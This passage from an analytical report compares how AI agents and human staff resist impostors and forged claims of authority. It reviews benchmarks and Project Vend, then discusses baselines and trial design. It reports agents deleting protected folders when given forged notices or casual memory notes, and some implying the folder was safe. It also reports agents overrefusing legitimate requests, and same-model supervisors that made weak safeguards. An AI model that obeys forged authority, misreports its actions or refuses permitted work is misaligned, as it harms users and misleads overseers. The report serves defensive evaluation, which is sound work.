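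Leong ran the test on 46 model endpoints (model versions offered through one institution's gateway) and got results for 45. Each condition had at least 150 trials. The agents also received the same order without its official heading, so the difference measures the effect of the forged authority.

| Model | Deleted, plain order | Deleted, forged notice | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
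| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| o4-mini | About 10% | 98% | 88 |
| o3 | About 0% | 77% | 77 |
| GPT-5.1 | 36% | 100% | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 100% | 38 |

Anthropic's models, from Sonnet to Opus, deleted nothing in more than 2,400 trials with explicit claims of authority. The difference from o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models, is far too large to be chance. But Leong could not find the log of individual trials for o3, so nobody can recheck the o3 figure. Newer models also tended to resist better than older ones from the same company. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often deleted the folder without the forged heading, so their 100% deletion rate with it overstates the effect of the claim of authority.

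The zero for Anthropic's models does not hold for every kind of attack. With a different kind, Leong got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to delete the files in 69.3% of trials. In October, Leong put a casual note from a colleague in the memory of ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. The colleague claimed no role or special permission and only said the folder held old scratch files. Each model complied in at least 71 of 150 trials, and the highest count was 150.

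Six of the models, including both Claude models, obeyed the casual note more often than the forged notice. Nothing in that test prohibited the deletion, but the result suggests that the Claude models' zero reflects suspicion of official-sounding demands rather than general caution about unverified messages. The callers at Twente also did well without a job title, and the DEF CON contestants who posed as colleagues did best when they didn't overdo their authority. An evaluator who tries only dramatic notices could easily pass an agent that would fall for a friendly excuse.

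### When the rules forbid the action

Claims of authority made more difference when the agent's standing instructions prohibited deletion. Leong tested three models under such a rule. A user asked for a deletion in every trial, and only the note in the agent's memory varied. A note claiming that the agent's permissions had been temporarily raised led to 53 deletions in 150 trials. There were no deletions when a note of the same length gave a practical reason for the deletion, or when there was no note.

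Hofling's experiment lacked this comparison, because every nurse heard from a caller with a title. But GPT-4.1-mini made 50 of the 53 deletions, complying in every trial. GPT-5.1 complied in three of 50 trials and GPT-5.5 in none. The safest conclusion is that, in at least one model, a false permission can override a rule that a plausible reason cannot.

A clear prohibition seems to protect most models. Leong tried 50 newly generated forged notices on 15 models whose instructions allowed them only to read files. The models attempted the deletion in 132 of 7,500 trials (1.8%), and GPT-4.1-mini made 120 of those attempts. Twelve models never attempted it. But both the instructions and the notices differed from those in the first test, so the rule may not be the only reason for the low rate. Explicit instructions also reduced disclosure among the people who played secretaries in the ViKing experiment.

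Software outside the model can enforce a rule more firmly. In a separate experiment, Leong had a program check each note for a valid digital signature before the agent saw it, and the program rejected all 750 notes that were forged, altered, reused or unsigned. The check worked less well against insiders, and when the request came through a deputy with a valid permission, the agents made deletions within the permission's limits in 31 of 42 trials. Similarly, *Aegis* found that limiting database access for voice agents in banking, IT support and logistics reduced the identity risks, but attempts to gain higher privileges remained a problem.

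### Three counts of the same deletions

The figures for o3 and o4-mini describe one forged notice. Leong also tried 50 differently worded notices on 29 models under the more permissive instructions, which gave 14,294 valid trials. The average success rate depended heavily on which delete commands counted:

| What counts as a success | Average across 29 models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Command names the protected folder | 1.2% | 0.5% to 2.1% |
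| Command covers the protected folder, including through a folder that contains it | 12.9% | 6.6% to 20.1% |
| Any delete command | 20.2% | 11.4% to 29.9% |

Leong chose the narrowest definition before collecting the data and added the 12.9% definition after seeing the results. Researchers should usually stick to the definition they chose in advance, but here the later one better reflects the harm, because many agents deleted the whole workspace, which normally deletes the protected folder inside it. In most of these cases the agent also said or implied that the protected folder was safe.

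On the narrow count, which excludes deletions of the containing folder, o3's rate fell from 77% with the original notice to 0% across the 50 new ones, and o4-mini's fell from 98% to 0.8%. Including those deletions raises the rates for the new notices to 2.7% and 12.0%. One reason for the drop is that the original notice named the folder and the new ones didn't. The increases of 77 and 88 points are therefore real results for one effective notice, but poor estimates of how often these models obey forged authority in general.

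### A manager, a VIP and a genuine customer

Support work is closer to the jobs that companies want agents to do. Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues (2026), in *DUMA-Bench*, tested 14 models on eight kinds of attack, one of which was identity spoofing at a support desk. The agent could look up accounts, verify customers, issue refunds and change email addresses. It faced three tasks:

- a caller claims a manager's authorisation to change the email address on an account
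- a self-described VIP demands an urgent refund without an identity check
- a genuine customer completes verification and asks for a refund

The researchers checked what had happened in the simulated system, such as whether the refund log contained a payment to an unverified person. They ran each task with the agent working alone and again with a simulated user played by GPT-4o-mini. The attack success rate for this support desk was 4.0% without the user and 16.9% with one.

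The increase makes sense, because a user can argue back after a refusal. But Aleksandrov and colleagues point out that adding a user also lengthened the conversations and changed how events unfolded, so persuasion may not explain the whole increase.

The 16.9% is not quite the rate at which impostors succeeded. The benchmark counts any failed security check as a successful attack, and the support-desk figure appears to average all three tasks, including the one with the genuine customer. Suppose each task had the same number of runs. If every failure came from the two impostors, they succeeded in

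$$\tfrac{3}{2}\times 16.9\%\approx 25\%$$

of their attempts. If agents also mishandled the genuine customer, the impostors did less well than that. Aleksandrov and colleagues give no separate rates for the manager, the VIP and the customer, so it is impossible to say which story worked better.

The number of runs is also unclear. Fourteen models, three tasks and five runs each should give 210 trials, but neither 4.0% nor 16.9% is a whole number of trials out of 210.

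The 16.9% average also probably depends a good deal on the mix of models. In further runs on nine of the 14 models, the support-desk rate with a simulated user was only 5.4%. The five models left out included all three from the GPT-5 family, which did worst on the benchmark as a whole. Across all eight kinds of attack, the rate with a simulated user ranged from 8.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 79.3% for GPT-5-nano. Most of those attacks didn't involve impersonation, so this range doesn't show which model is hardest to fool with a false identity.

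### Promises without tools

Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, used 100 attack scripts in ten customer-service settings, such as an airline, a hotel and a bank. The simulated customers wanted refunds and other concessions to which they weren't entitled. After adjusting for the setting and the judge, Zhang estimated these success rates:

| Model | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
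| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% | 20.9% to 31.7% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 16.1% to 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 10.2% to 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 5.7% to 12.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% | 3.9% to 10.7% |

These agents had no tools, and each wrote one reply. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 rated how far each reply went along with the attack, including replies they had written themselves. Because the agents could not pay anybody, a high score means only that the agent seemed willing to grant the concession.

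Most of the scripts used tricks of wording or message structure, not a false identity. The group closest to forged authority claims, which included messages posing as system overrides, had the lowest adjusted success rate, at 10.2%. But Zhang labels this group inconsistently, so the figure may also cover other attacks.

The setting affected the success rate more than the model did, so the same model could look safe or unsafe depending on which business the tester invented. Attacks succeeded about 56% of the time at the airline and between 2% and 6% of the time at the healthcare portal, the second-hand marketplace and the housing service. The 100 scripts were spread over ten settings, so the airline figure is based on only about ten scripts, and one lenient set of airline instructions could have affected all of them.

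### Voice agents at a bank

*VAmoS Bench* is the test most like an impostor phoning a call centre. Its voice agents play Riley, who handles credit cards for a fictional bank and can freeze, cancel, replace or activate them. Riley may not reveal or change anything until the caller gives the last four digits of a card, a name, and an address or phone number that all match the bank's records. A simulated caller speaks to the agent, and a model then grades the conversation and the changes in the bank's database.

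Eleven agents each took every call three times, which gives 33 calls per scenario. The agents handled all 33 correctly when the caller claimed to be a branch manager, 32 when a supposed bank employee applied pressure, and 29 when the caller claimed to have passed verification earlier. The impostors therefore succeeded in at most five of 99 calls, and the agents may have mishandled some of those five for another reason.

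GPT-4.1-mini supplied the reasoning for at least five of the eleven agents. That model obeyed Leong's forged notice every time, but it seems to have resisted most of the callers posing as bank staff. The most likely explanation is Riley's procedure, which specifies what a caller must prove and what to do if the proof fails. However, the tests differ in many other ways, and three scenarios are too few to be sure. Several of the agents also shared a model and much of their software, so the 99 calls are far from independent.

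Agents sometimes leaked information even when they correctly refused to act for an unverified caller, because they told the caller which detail was wrong. US Mobile's employees gave away parts of addresses in much the same way.

Veris AI, which published the benchmark, also sells the platform it runs on. Its follow-up, *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), tested fourteen voice systems on calls to an energy company, some with angry callers or a television in the background. The agents usually followed the verification step but often failed to make the account changes that verified customers wanted. In the first benchmark, the best agent completed only 71% of its calls.

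### Personal agents on newer models

The broadest tests of newer models involve personal agents, which pay bills, shop and answer messages for one person. The impostor poses as someone that person might trust, such as a spouse, a colleague or an official. These agents don't serve customers and often have no verification procedure, so they are a poor substitute for a help desk. But the tests do measure completed actions, because an attack succeeds only if the agent loses money or leaks sensitive information.

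In *SEA*, GPT-5.4 played the impostor in 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. GPT-6 did best on the Chinese tasks, failing 16.9% of them, followed by GPT-5.4 at 18.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 35.0%. The small model Qwen3-8B did worst, at 84.3%. He and colleagues did not test GPT-6 in English, where the other models failed between 38.8% and 94.4% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 failed 43.1% of the English tasks, more than twice its rate in Chinese. The two sets also have different stories and impostors, so language is only one possible reason for the gap.

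The same group then gave the impostor forged images, documents, websites and videos. He, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal-SEA*, tested seven models on 608 tasks:

| Model | Attack success, Chinese tasks | Attack success, English tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.9% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.7% | 13.4% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 18.0% | 10.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 23.7% | 17.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 29.1% | 18.8% |
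| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.8% | 34.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 36.7% | 22.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did worse here than the older GPT-5.4 did on the Chinese tasks in *SEA*, but this doesn't show that OpenAI's models became easier to fool. The second test had different tasks, forged evidence and another model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, as the impostor.

Each attempt in these tests is also a whole conversation, sometimes dozens of messages long. The impostor builds trust, asks for something small, moves on to more serious requests and changes tactics after a refusal. A rate of 17% per conversation could therefore come from a much lower rate per request.

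### Evidence that the impostor controls

In *SEA*, even the most careful model verified fewer than a third of the claims it could have checked. Agents in *Multimodal-SEA* checked more often, but adding forged content to 86 scenarios raised both the share of claims they verified, from 54.7% to 65.1%, and the impostor's success rate, from 19.9% to 29.2%.

A check is much more useful if it relies on a source the impostor didn't provide, as when the hospital calls a doctor back on a number it already has. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol compared a screenshot of a holiday offer with a brochure, an app and a website, found that they agreed, and paid, but the impostor had supplied all four. The impostors' average success rate was 19.9% when agents had little chance of checking a story independently, and 27.4% when accomplices were also available to confirm it.

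Extra safety rules reduced the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 34.8% to 10.8% on the Chinese tasks. But the model became worse at recognising forged content, so it was probably refusing more requests in general. For MiniMax-M3 on the English tasks, the same rules made almost no difference. Claude Opus 5, the hardest model to fool, also turned down 32.1% of legitimate requests.

The impostor's skill affects these scores, as it did in the DEF CON contests. Against Qwen3-8B, attacks that people designed with advice from anti-fraud specialists succeeded 84.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the best set designed by a language model.

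Automated attackers can improve with practice. Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, had one agent try to get private information from another, and had a model rewrite the attacker's instructions after studying earlier attempts. The attacks developed from direct requests into impersonation and forged consent. With GPT-4.1-mini as both attacker and defender, a score for how much information leaked, and how fast, rose from 3.4% to 76.0%. Instructing the defender to check identities strictly lowered the score to 2.5%. Another round of attacks raised it to 42.2%, and further defences reduced it to 7.1%. A test with a fixed script would have recorded only one of these scores, and could have made the same agent look either safe or highly vulnerable.

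### An impostor chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small, real shop that an agent called Claudius ran in the company's offices, taking orders from staff over a chat service. In the project's second phase, Claudius used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as the shop's chief executive.

Staff held a vote on what to call the new chief executive. One employee told Claudius that their entire part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. Claudius accepted the claim without evidence. After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", it announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to restore Seymour Cash to the role.

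Claudius believed the claim and acted on it, treating Mihir as holding the office and announcing the result. Anthropic doesn't report that Mihir used the position to obtain anything. The case shows that an unsupported claim could change who the agent took orders from. The employees were testing the agent for fun over several months, and nobody counted how many tricks they tried, so the case can't be used to calculate a success rate.

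The supervising agent, Seymour Cash, was a weak safeguard. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that it ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. The IRS managers who told employees to help the caller were no better as a second opinion. The shop benefited more from making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, although these were not designed to catch impostors.

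Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters try to trick the agent in their own newsroom. According to Particle News' summary of the trial, *Anthropic's AI Vending Test Exposes Real-World Weaknesses to Social Engineering*, the reporters used fabricated documents, including fake board minutes, to persuade the agent to stop seeking a profit and to sideline Seymour Cash. The shop gave away stock and approved purchases of a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish.

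## What a fair human baseline has to match

Suppose a company tests an AI agent that will handle account changes and finds that it accepts 10% of forged claims of authority. The main results for people would let the company call this agent either far safer than a person or several times worse:

| Who got the call | Request | What the caller knew | Complied | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
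| US tax agency staff, 2001 | Change password | Staff contact details | 71 of 100 contacted | 71% | 61% to 79% |
| US tax agency staff, 2004 | Give login name, change password | Staff contact details | 35 of 100 contacted | 35% | 26% to 45% |
| US tax agency staff, 2007 | Give login name, change password | Staff contact details | 61 of 102 contacted | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| Night nurses, 1966 | Overdose of an unknown drug | Ward and patient's name | 21 of 22 reached | 95% | 78% to 99% |
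| Nurses free to consult, 1977 | Overdose of Valium | A real doctor's name | 2 of 18 reached | 11% | 3% to 33% |
| Dutch academics, unwarned | Install a program | Staff contact details | 12 of 26 who answered | 46% | 29% to 65% |
| US students, warned | Social Security number | Student's contact details | 1 of 58 who answered | 2% | 0.3% to 9% |
| US university staff, recorded call | Last four digits of that number | Work phone number | 111 of 3,000 dialled | 3.7% | 3.1% to 4.4% |
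| Bank staff | Banking username and password | A colleague's inside knowledge | 16 of 50, after several contacts | 32% | 21% to 46% |
| Staff at three large mobile carriers | Move a phone number | Name, number, a recent call or payment | 30 of 30 calls | 100% | 89% to 100% |
| Staff at two mobile resellers | Move a phone number | Name and number | 9 of 20 calls | 45% | 26% to 66% |
| People playing secretaries, strictest instructions | Password or other secret | Little about the company | 20 of 60 who answered | 33% | 23% to 46% |
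| Social-Engineer's clients, live calls | A minimum amount of data | Not published | 3,017 of 5,690 conversations | 53% | 52% to 54% |
| Keepnet's clients, automated calls | Sensitive information | Not published | About 213 of 3,279 called | 6.5% | 5.7% to 7.4% |

The 14 rates average 42%. Dividing total successes by total attempts gives 29%, or 9% without Social-Engineer's calls, which make up nearly half of the attempts. None of these figures estimates how often any real group of people complies. The two pooled rates depend mostly on how many calls each tester made, and all three figures combine requests involving drug overdoses with requests for details of internal projects.

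Choosing the closest row is better than averaging, but it can still mislead. The carriers' customer service staff had the job most like the agent's, though their 100% reflects the weak rules that Lee and colleagues found at the carriers. Staff working under the agent's rules might have refused most of the callers, so comparing the agent's 10% with that 100% could overstate the agent's advantage.

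### The same test for both

*CogArena* (2026), a set of psychology experiments for AI agents, also takes most of its human figures from published studies. Its designers acknowledge that an agent's score compares it with the earlier study's result, not with people taking the same test. In one task, their pictures are probably easier to recognise than the original photographs. People would likely beat the published human score on the new version, so the agents look better than they should.

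Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, recommend giving people and algorithms the same trials, or at least trials with the same main features. For forged claims of authority, a fair comparison would need to match the following:

- The people should do the job that the agent will do, with the training that staff normally get for it.
- Both should follow the same written policy. Among people playing secretaries, stricter instructions cut disclosure from 77% to 33%.
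- Both should have the same account tools, and the software should block the same actions. The resellers' staff could move a number without authenticating the caller only because nothing stopped them.
- The caller should make the same request. The students who almost never gave their Social Security numbers gave their email addresses 75% of the time.
- The caller should know the same facts and have the same number of tries.
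- The channel should be the same. A typed conversation leaves out accents, background noise and misheard digits.
- Both should be equally free to consult a colleague or call the customer back.

A test of staff and agents should vary how much the caller knows separately from whether they can phone someone to check the caller's story. In *SEA*, He and colleagues changed both at once between the second and third of their four difficulty levels. At the lower two levels, the impostor knew little about the user, and the agent could phone relatives who would deny the false story. At the third, the impostor knew such things as the user's medical records and past transactions, and the agent could reach nobody. Impostors succeeded much more often at that level, which He and colleagues attribute to the lack of anyone to ask. They may be right, but the impostor also knew far more, and the agents rarely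 checked claims even when they could.

One phone call to check a request can decide the outcome. *Multimodal-SEA* describes a family travel scenario in which an agent running on Qwen 3.8 Flash phoned the user's real spouse, learned that the request was false and paid nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $2,400 without calling the concierge to check. However, GPT-5.6 Sol had a harder version of the task, with accomplices ready to back up the story, so these results don't show that Qwen is the more careful model.

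The agents in *Agents of Chaos* often couldn't reach a trusted person outside the platforms that an attacker might control. An employee who can walk over to a manager's desk has an advantage over them. Whether the test should let employees do this depends on what the agent will be able to do once deployed.

Cowley and colleagues also point out that people tire and forget, while an algorithm can repeat a task indefinitely. Researchers comparing abilities may want to remove this handicap with short sessions and written notes. A company measuring how its staff perform in an ordinary week should leave it in and include calls at the end of a long shift.

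Even a well-matched comparison may not carry over to other tricks. Two studies have compared people and agents on dark patterns, which are web designs that manipulate users into actions such as buying unwanted insurance. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) found no detectable difference. Its 29 human participants avoided the tricks 67.5% of the time, and its five agents did so between 62.4% and 68.3% of the time. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) found that agents were more susceptible. In its main set of 600 tasks, the tricks worked on people 31% of the time and on agents between 60% and 79% of the time.

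The people did about equally well in both experiments, since a 67.5% avoidance rate means the tricks worked 32.5% of the time. But the agents did much worse in *DECEPTICON*, including some that ran on the same models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both experiments used false signs of popularity, such as invented reviews. Agents fell for these less than 10% of the time in *SusBench* and between 60% and 94% of the time in *DECEPTICON*. The designs of the tricks differed, as did some of the software around the models. A company could therefore get opposite results from two fair tests that used different pretexts.

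### Typical staff, trained staff and the whole process

A baseline of typical staff shows what an impostor would meet today. It should sample the people who now do the job, including new starters and temporary workers. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That suits a general measure of human ability but not this baseline, because most adults have never worked on a help desk or learned its rules.

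A baseline of trained staff following a good procedure shows what people can achieve. The company needs this figure if it could spend the agent's budget on better training instead. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems plan research, uses an even higher baseline, the best human attempt at each task. It recruited 24 experienced researchers, paid them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours, and had at least two of them attempt each task.

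Taking the best attempt as the human baseline would be misleading for security, because an impostor benefits from the worst attempt. It makes sense for research, where one good idea may be enough. If each worker accepts 35% of forged claims and two workers independently handle the same one, the better attempt fails only about 12% of the time ($0.35^2$), but at least one worker accepts the claim 58% of the time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to justify any human statistic that is neither the average nor the measure they used for the model.

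The third baseline is the whole staffed process that the agent would replace, including second approvals, call-backs and blocks in the account system. In an invented example, staff accept 35% of forged claims and the agent accepts 10%. The company then calls the customer back on the number it already holds, which stops four out of five wrongly approved changes:

| Process | Forged claims that lead to an account change |
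|---|---|
| Staff alone | 35% |
| Staff with call-back | 7% |
| Agent alone | 10% |
| Agent with call-back | 2% |

The agent is much better than the staff it replaces. But if the company drops the call-back when it installs the agent, impostors will succeed more often than before. The 2% also assumes that the call-back catches the same share of the agent's mistakes as of the staff's, which the company would have to test.

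If a person will supervise the agent, the pair needs its own success rate. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people and agents on the same websites, then had other participants oversee an agent by watching a video of it doing the task. An equivalent test for a call centre would measure how often a supervisor notices that the agent is about to help an impostor.

### Five calls or a hundred tries

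An impostor who fails can try again. If the tries are independent, his chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is $1-(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the success rate per try. At 35% per call, he has an 88% chance after five calls. At 2% per try, he has an 87% chance after 100 tries. So an agent that is over 17 times safer per try gives almost no extra protection against someone who can make 20 times as many tries. The company can reduce this advantage by limiting failed attempts, but the limit has to apply to the attacker and not just to each account, since he may not care whose account he gets.

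The tries are not independent for either people or agents. Some employees are more suspicious than others, so an impostor who keeps reaching the same suspicious employee gains little by calling back. If he reaches a random employee each time, the formula still works with the average rate, as long as employees don't warn each other.

Warnings can make a large difference. Suppose that each employee who refuses also raises an alarm with probability $r$, and that an alarm ends the attack. The chance of success within $n$ calls is then

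$$p\,\frac{1-q^n}{1-q}, \qquad q=(1-p)(1-r)$$

With $p$ at 35% and five calls, the impostor's chance of success is 88% if nobody raises the alarm. An alarm rate of 8%, about the reporting rate in the 2007 tax agency audit, lowers it to 80%, and a rate of 50% lowers it to 52%. At the 50% rate, further calls would barely help him because somebody has nearly always raised the alarm by then.

Copies of one model share the same weaknesses. A compliance rate of 2% could mean that every wording works on one try in 50, or that one wording in 50 works every time and the rest never work. If an attacker repeats a single wording 100 times, his chance of getting in at least once is 87% in the first case but only 2% in the second. If he changes the wording each time, his chance is 87% in both cases.

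The harm after an attacker first gets in also depends on how reliably his wording works. A wording that always works would open the next 100 accounts too, whereas one that works on one try in 50 would open about two of them. Real agents probably fall between these extremes. Once the company discovers the weakness, it can correct every copy of the agent at once, which it can't do with a call centre full of people.

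The support-desk tests by Aleksandrov and colleagues show some of this clustering. Across nine models, agents passed 94.6% of individual trials. If every trial had the same independent chance of success, agents would pass all five repeats of a task about 76% of the time ($0.946^5$). They actually did so 87% of the time, so the failures were concentrated in certain tasks or models. Agents failed at least once in five repeats 13% of the time, about half the 24% that the formula predicts.

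Attackers who vary their approach can keep succeeding. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition to hijack agents with instructions hidden in material they read. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the competitors as a group did not run out of successful attacks. But they could adapt a method that had worked on another model, so not every success exposed a separate weakness.

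### A second copy as a safeguard

Shared weaknesses also limit the value of having one agent check another. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how often copies of the same small model got the same questions wrong. Across four model families, the average correlation between two copies' errors was 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. They estimated the number of independent forecasters that $N$ copies are worth as

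$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. Ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and no number of copies could be worth more than $1/\rho$, or about 1.5. The correlation between models from different families was lower, at 0.40.

If two agents each accept a fraction $p$ of forged claims and both must approve a change, the share that gets past both is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

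If $p$ is 10%, two agents with independent errors would let through 1%. Two copies of one model would let through about 7%, and two models from different families about 5%. These percentages are illustrative, because the correlations come from questions about common misconceptions, not from dealing with impostors. But they suggest why Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model as the shop agent it supervised, was such a weak safeguard.

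*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for the errors of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 forecasting questions. These figures probably exaggerate how alike the models are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If half of the events happened and two forecasters made unrelated guesses with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, their errors would still correlate at 0.8.

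Human colleagues also share weaknesses, since a good pretext will fool many of them. A fair comparison would have to measure how often the same call fools both of two employees, and how often it fools both of two agents.

### What 300 refusals establish

An agent that refuses 300 forged claims out of 300 could still accept about 1% of them. The upper limit is the rate at which a perfect record would occur only 5% of the time:

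$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{300}=1\%$$

At a true rate of 1%, an attacker with 100 independent tries would have a 63% chance of getting in.

The 1% limit also applies only to the attack that was tested. The Claude models that never obeyed Leong's forged notices often obeyed a casual note from a colleague.

### Turning away the real customer

An agent that refuses everybody never helps an impostor, so a test that counts only successful attacks would give it a perfect score. In *SEA*, GPT-5.4 with extra safety instructions fell for only 0.6% of the attacks in Chinese. But it also refused 55% of legitimate requests from the user's real contacts, even though He and colleagues gave it every means of checking them. Without the extra instructions, it refused 45%.

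Three weaker models, including Qwen3-8B, carried out every legitimate request but verified at most one in eight of them first. He and colleagues then trained a version of Qwen3-8B on simulated attacks. It refused only 5% of legitimate requests and completed 77.5% after verification, although impostors still succeeded in 38.8% of the Chinese attack tasks.

The right balance depends on how rare impostors are. In an invented example, 10,000 people contact a company and ten of them are impostors. A strict agent with GPT-5.4's two rates would probably stop all ten but turn away about 5,500 genuine customers. A lenient agent that accepts 35% of impostors and refuses 2% of genuine customers would let in three or four impostors and turn away about 200 customers. The strict agent refuses about 1,500 more customers for each extra impostor it stops. That might be acceptable when the request is to empty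 a pension account, but hardly when it is to change a delivery address.

An average rate of false refusals can also hide who is harmed most. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026) covers blind and low-vision people's experiences of proving their identity to US government services. For several of them, the phone was the main accessible way to deal with the Social Security Administration. Additional refusals on that line would hurt them more than they would hurt customers who can easily use a website or a face scan.

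Weak checks can also put some customers at more risk than others. Lee and colleagues suspected that the carriers' practices put low-income customers at greater risk, because these customers are more likely to have prepaid accounts. A trial should report false refusals and successful impostors separately for different groups of customers, if it has enough calls.

### A matched trial of one request

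There appears to be no published trial in which call-centre staff and an AI agent faced the same forged claims. A company that uses both could run one using only requests to change the phone number on a customer's account. Genuine customers routinely make this request, granting it to an impostor is dangerous, and the account system keeps a clear record of the change.

As in the SIM-swap test, the researchers would own the accounts the impostors target, so a successful call would harm nobody. The company's phone system would randomly send each test call to a staff member or the agent. Both would work under the same policy, with the same tools and blocks. The callers would use the same pretexts, know the same facts about the customer and have up to three tries per account. Somebody playing the real customer would answer the number on file, so a call-back could expose the impostor. An attack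 would count as a success only if the phone number in the account system changed.

The trial has to include genuine callers. Volunteers would phone about their own accounts, and some should have forgotten a PIN or have a bad line, because staff most easily mistake such customers for impostors. All the test calls would arrive among the company's ordinary calls. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of phishing emails written by language models, shows the limits of a simpler design. Its participants knew the messages were simulated. The researchers could therefore ask for their reasoning, but did not try to estimate how often such messages would succeed in a real inbox.

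Staff would have to agree beforehand to unannounced tests sometime in the coming months. That might make them more careful than usual, but they probably couldn't stay suspicious of every caller for that long. Participants can also miss a trick when they are busy with another task. Guo and colleagues described their experiment as simulated online shopping, and 25 of the 29 participants believed the tricks came from the websites themselves.

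The number of calls depends on the difference that the company wants to detect. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between $p_1$ and $p_2$, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

attempts, where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. To tell 10% from 5%, the trial needs about 435 impostor attempts for staff and another 435 for the agent. A difference between 35% and 10% would take only about 43 for each.

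These numbers assume independent attempts, so the real trial would have to be larger. If each employee takes ten impostor calls, and results for the same employee have a correlation of 0.05, the staff group needs about 1.45 times as many calls, or around 630 calls to 63 people. The agent's results would cluster by pretext instead, so the researchers should use many pretexts with a few calls each.

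Detecting the same difference in false refusals would take at least 435 genuine calls per group. More would be better, partly to keep impostors rare enough that the staff behave normally.

Cowley and colleagues recommend running a small pilot and reporting both kinds of error, how much individuals vary, and how long they take. They advise against using members of the research team as participants. In this trial, the team should also keep the pretexts secret from whoever writes the agent's instructions, or the agent would have an unfair chance to prepare.

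### Simulated employees

Having language models play the staff would be much cheaper. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*. They built 30 tests from 15 published studies of people and had twelve models play the participants. The models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100. Larger models often scored lower, and GPT-4.1 came last, about ten points behind the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini.

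The models did worst on tests of behaviour, and even a high behaviour score would not make them a usable baseline. Li and colleagues based this score on how much the simulated people's behaviour changed between two conditions. A simulation gets 50 points if behaviour doesn't change, and 100 only if it changes a hundredfold in the right direction, whatever the size of the real effect. It could therefore score well even if its compliance rate, the figure a human baseline needs, were completely unrealistic.

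Simulated people can also behave far too much alike. One test measured whether people share more accurate information when they see a link to a privacy policy. With one kind of character description, at least 99 of the 100 simulated participants gave false details both with and without the link. None of the 30 tests involved a phone call. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), which used language models to play both sides of a scam, also warns that such role-play can't fully capture real people's behavior, including their emotions and what they do outside the conversation.

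### Better than people, or safe enough?

Beating the human baseline may be too easy. Staff at the three large carriers let in every impostor, so an agent that turned away one in 50 would count as an improvement. The human rate can also vary so much, as it did at the tax agency, that the same agent could pass in one year and fail in another. Guo and colleagues argue that agents should resist manipulation better than people do instead of copying their weaknesses, because agents and people both fell for about a third of the tricks.

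The alternative is an absolute standard, such as a maximum success rate for impostors. This is very hard to verify if attackers can keep trying. Suppose the company wants no more than a 5% chance that somebody gets in within 1,000 independent tries. Each try would need to have less than about a 1 in 19,500 chance of success. Showing this with 95% confidence would take around 58,000 trials without a successful impersonation, and the result would still apply only to the attacks tested.

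An absolute rule about what the agent can do is easier to check. Abbas and Xu argue that proof of identity must come from a security component outside the model, and that nothing said in a conversation should create or change a user's permissions. The company could then test the software that enforces the rule, since that software is much more predictable than a language model.

The main objection to an absolute standard is that companies would let in more impostors while they wait for an agent to meet it. If staff accept 35% of forged claims and the available agent accepts 5%, a company that keeps its staff until an agent reaches 0.1% lets in seven times as many impostors in the meantime as it would with the available agent. This assumes that both face the same number of attempts, and the agent's advantage would shrink if attackers could try it far more often.

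A strict rule also locks out some genuine customers. Someone who has lost her phone and forgotten her PIN can't pass the outside check, so the company needs another way to let her back in, such as sending her to a shop or having a manager decide. Impostors will learn to tell the same story. The rule therefore protects only the ordinary route, while a person or an agent still has to judge the exceptions, and the impostors' success rate there matters as much as before.

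The objection is a good reason not to demand perfection before using an agent, but it doesn't justify leaving out checks that software can enforce. A company can add those checks for both staff and agents, then compare the agent with the whole staffed process on the cases that still need judgement.
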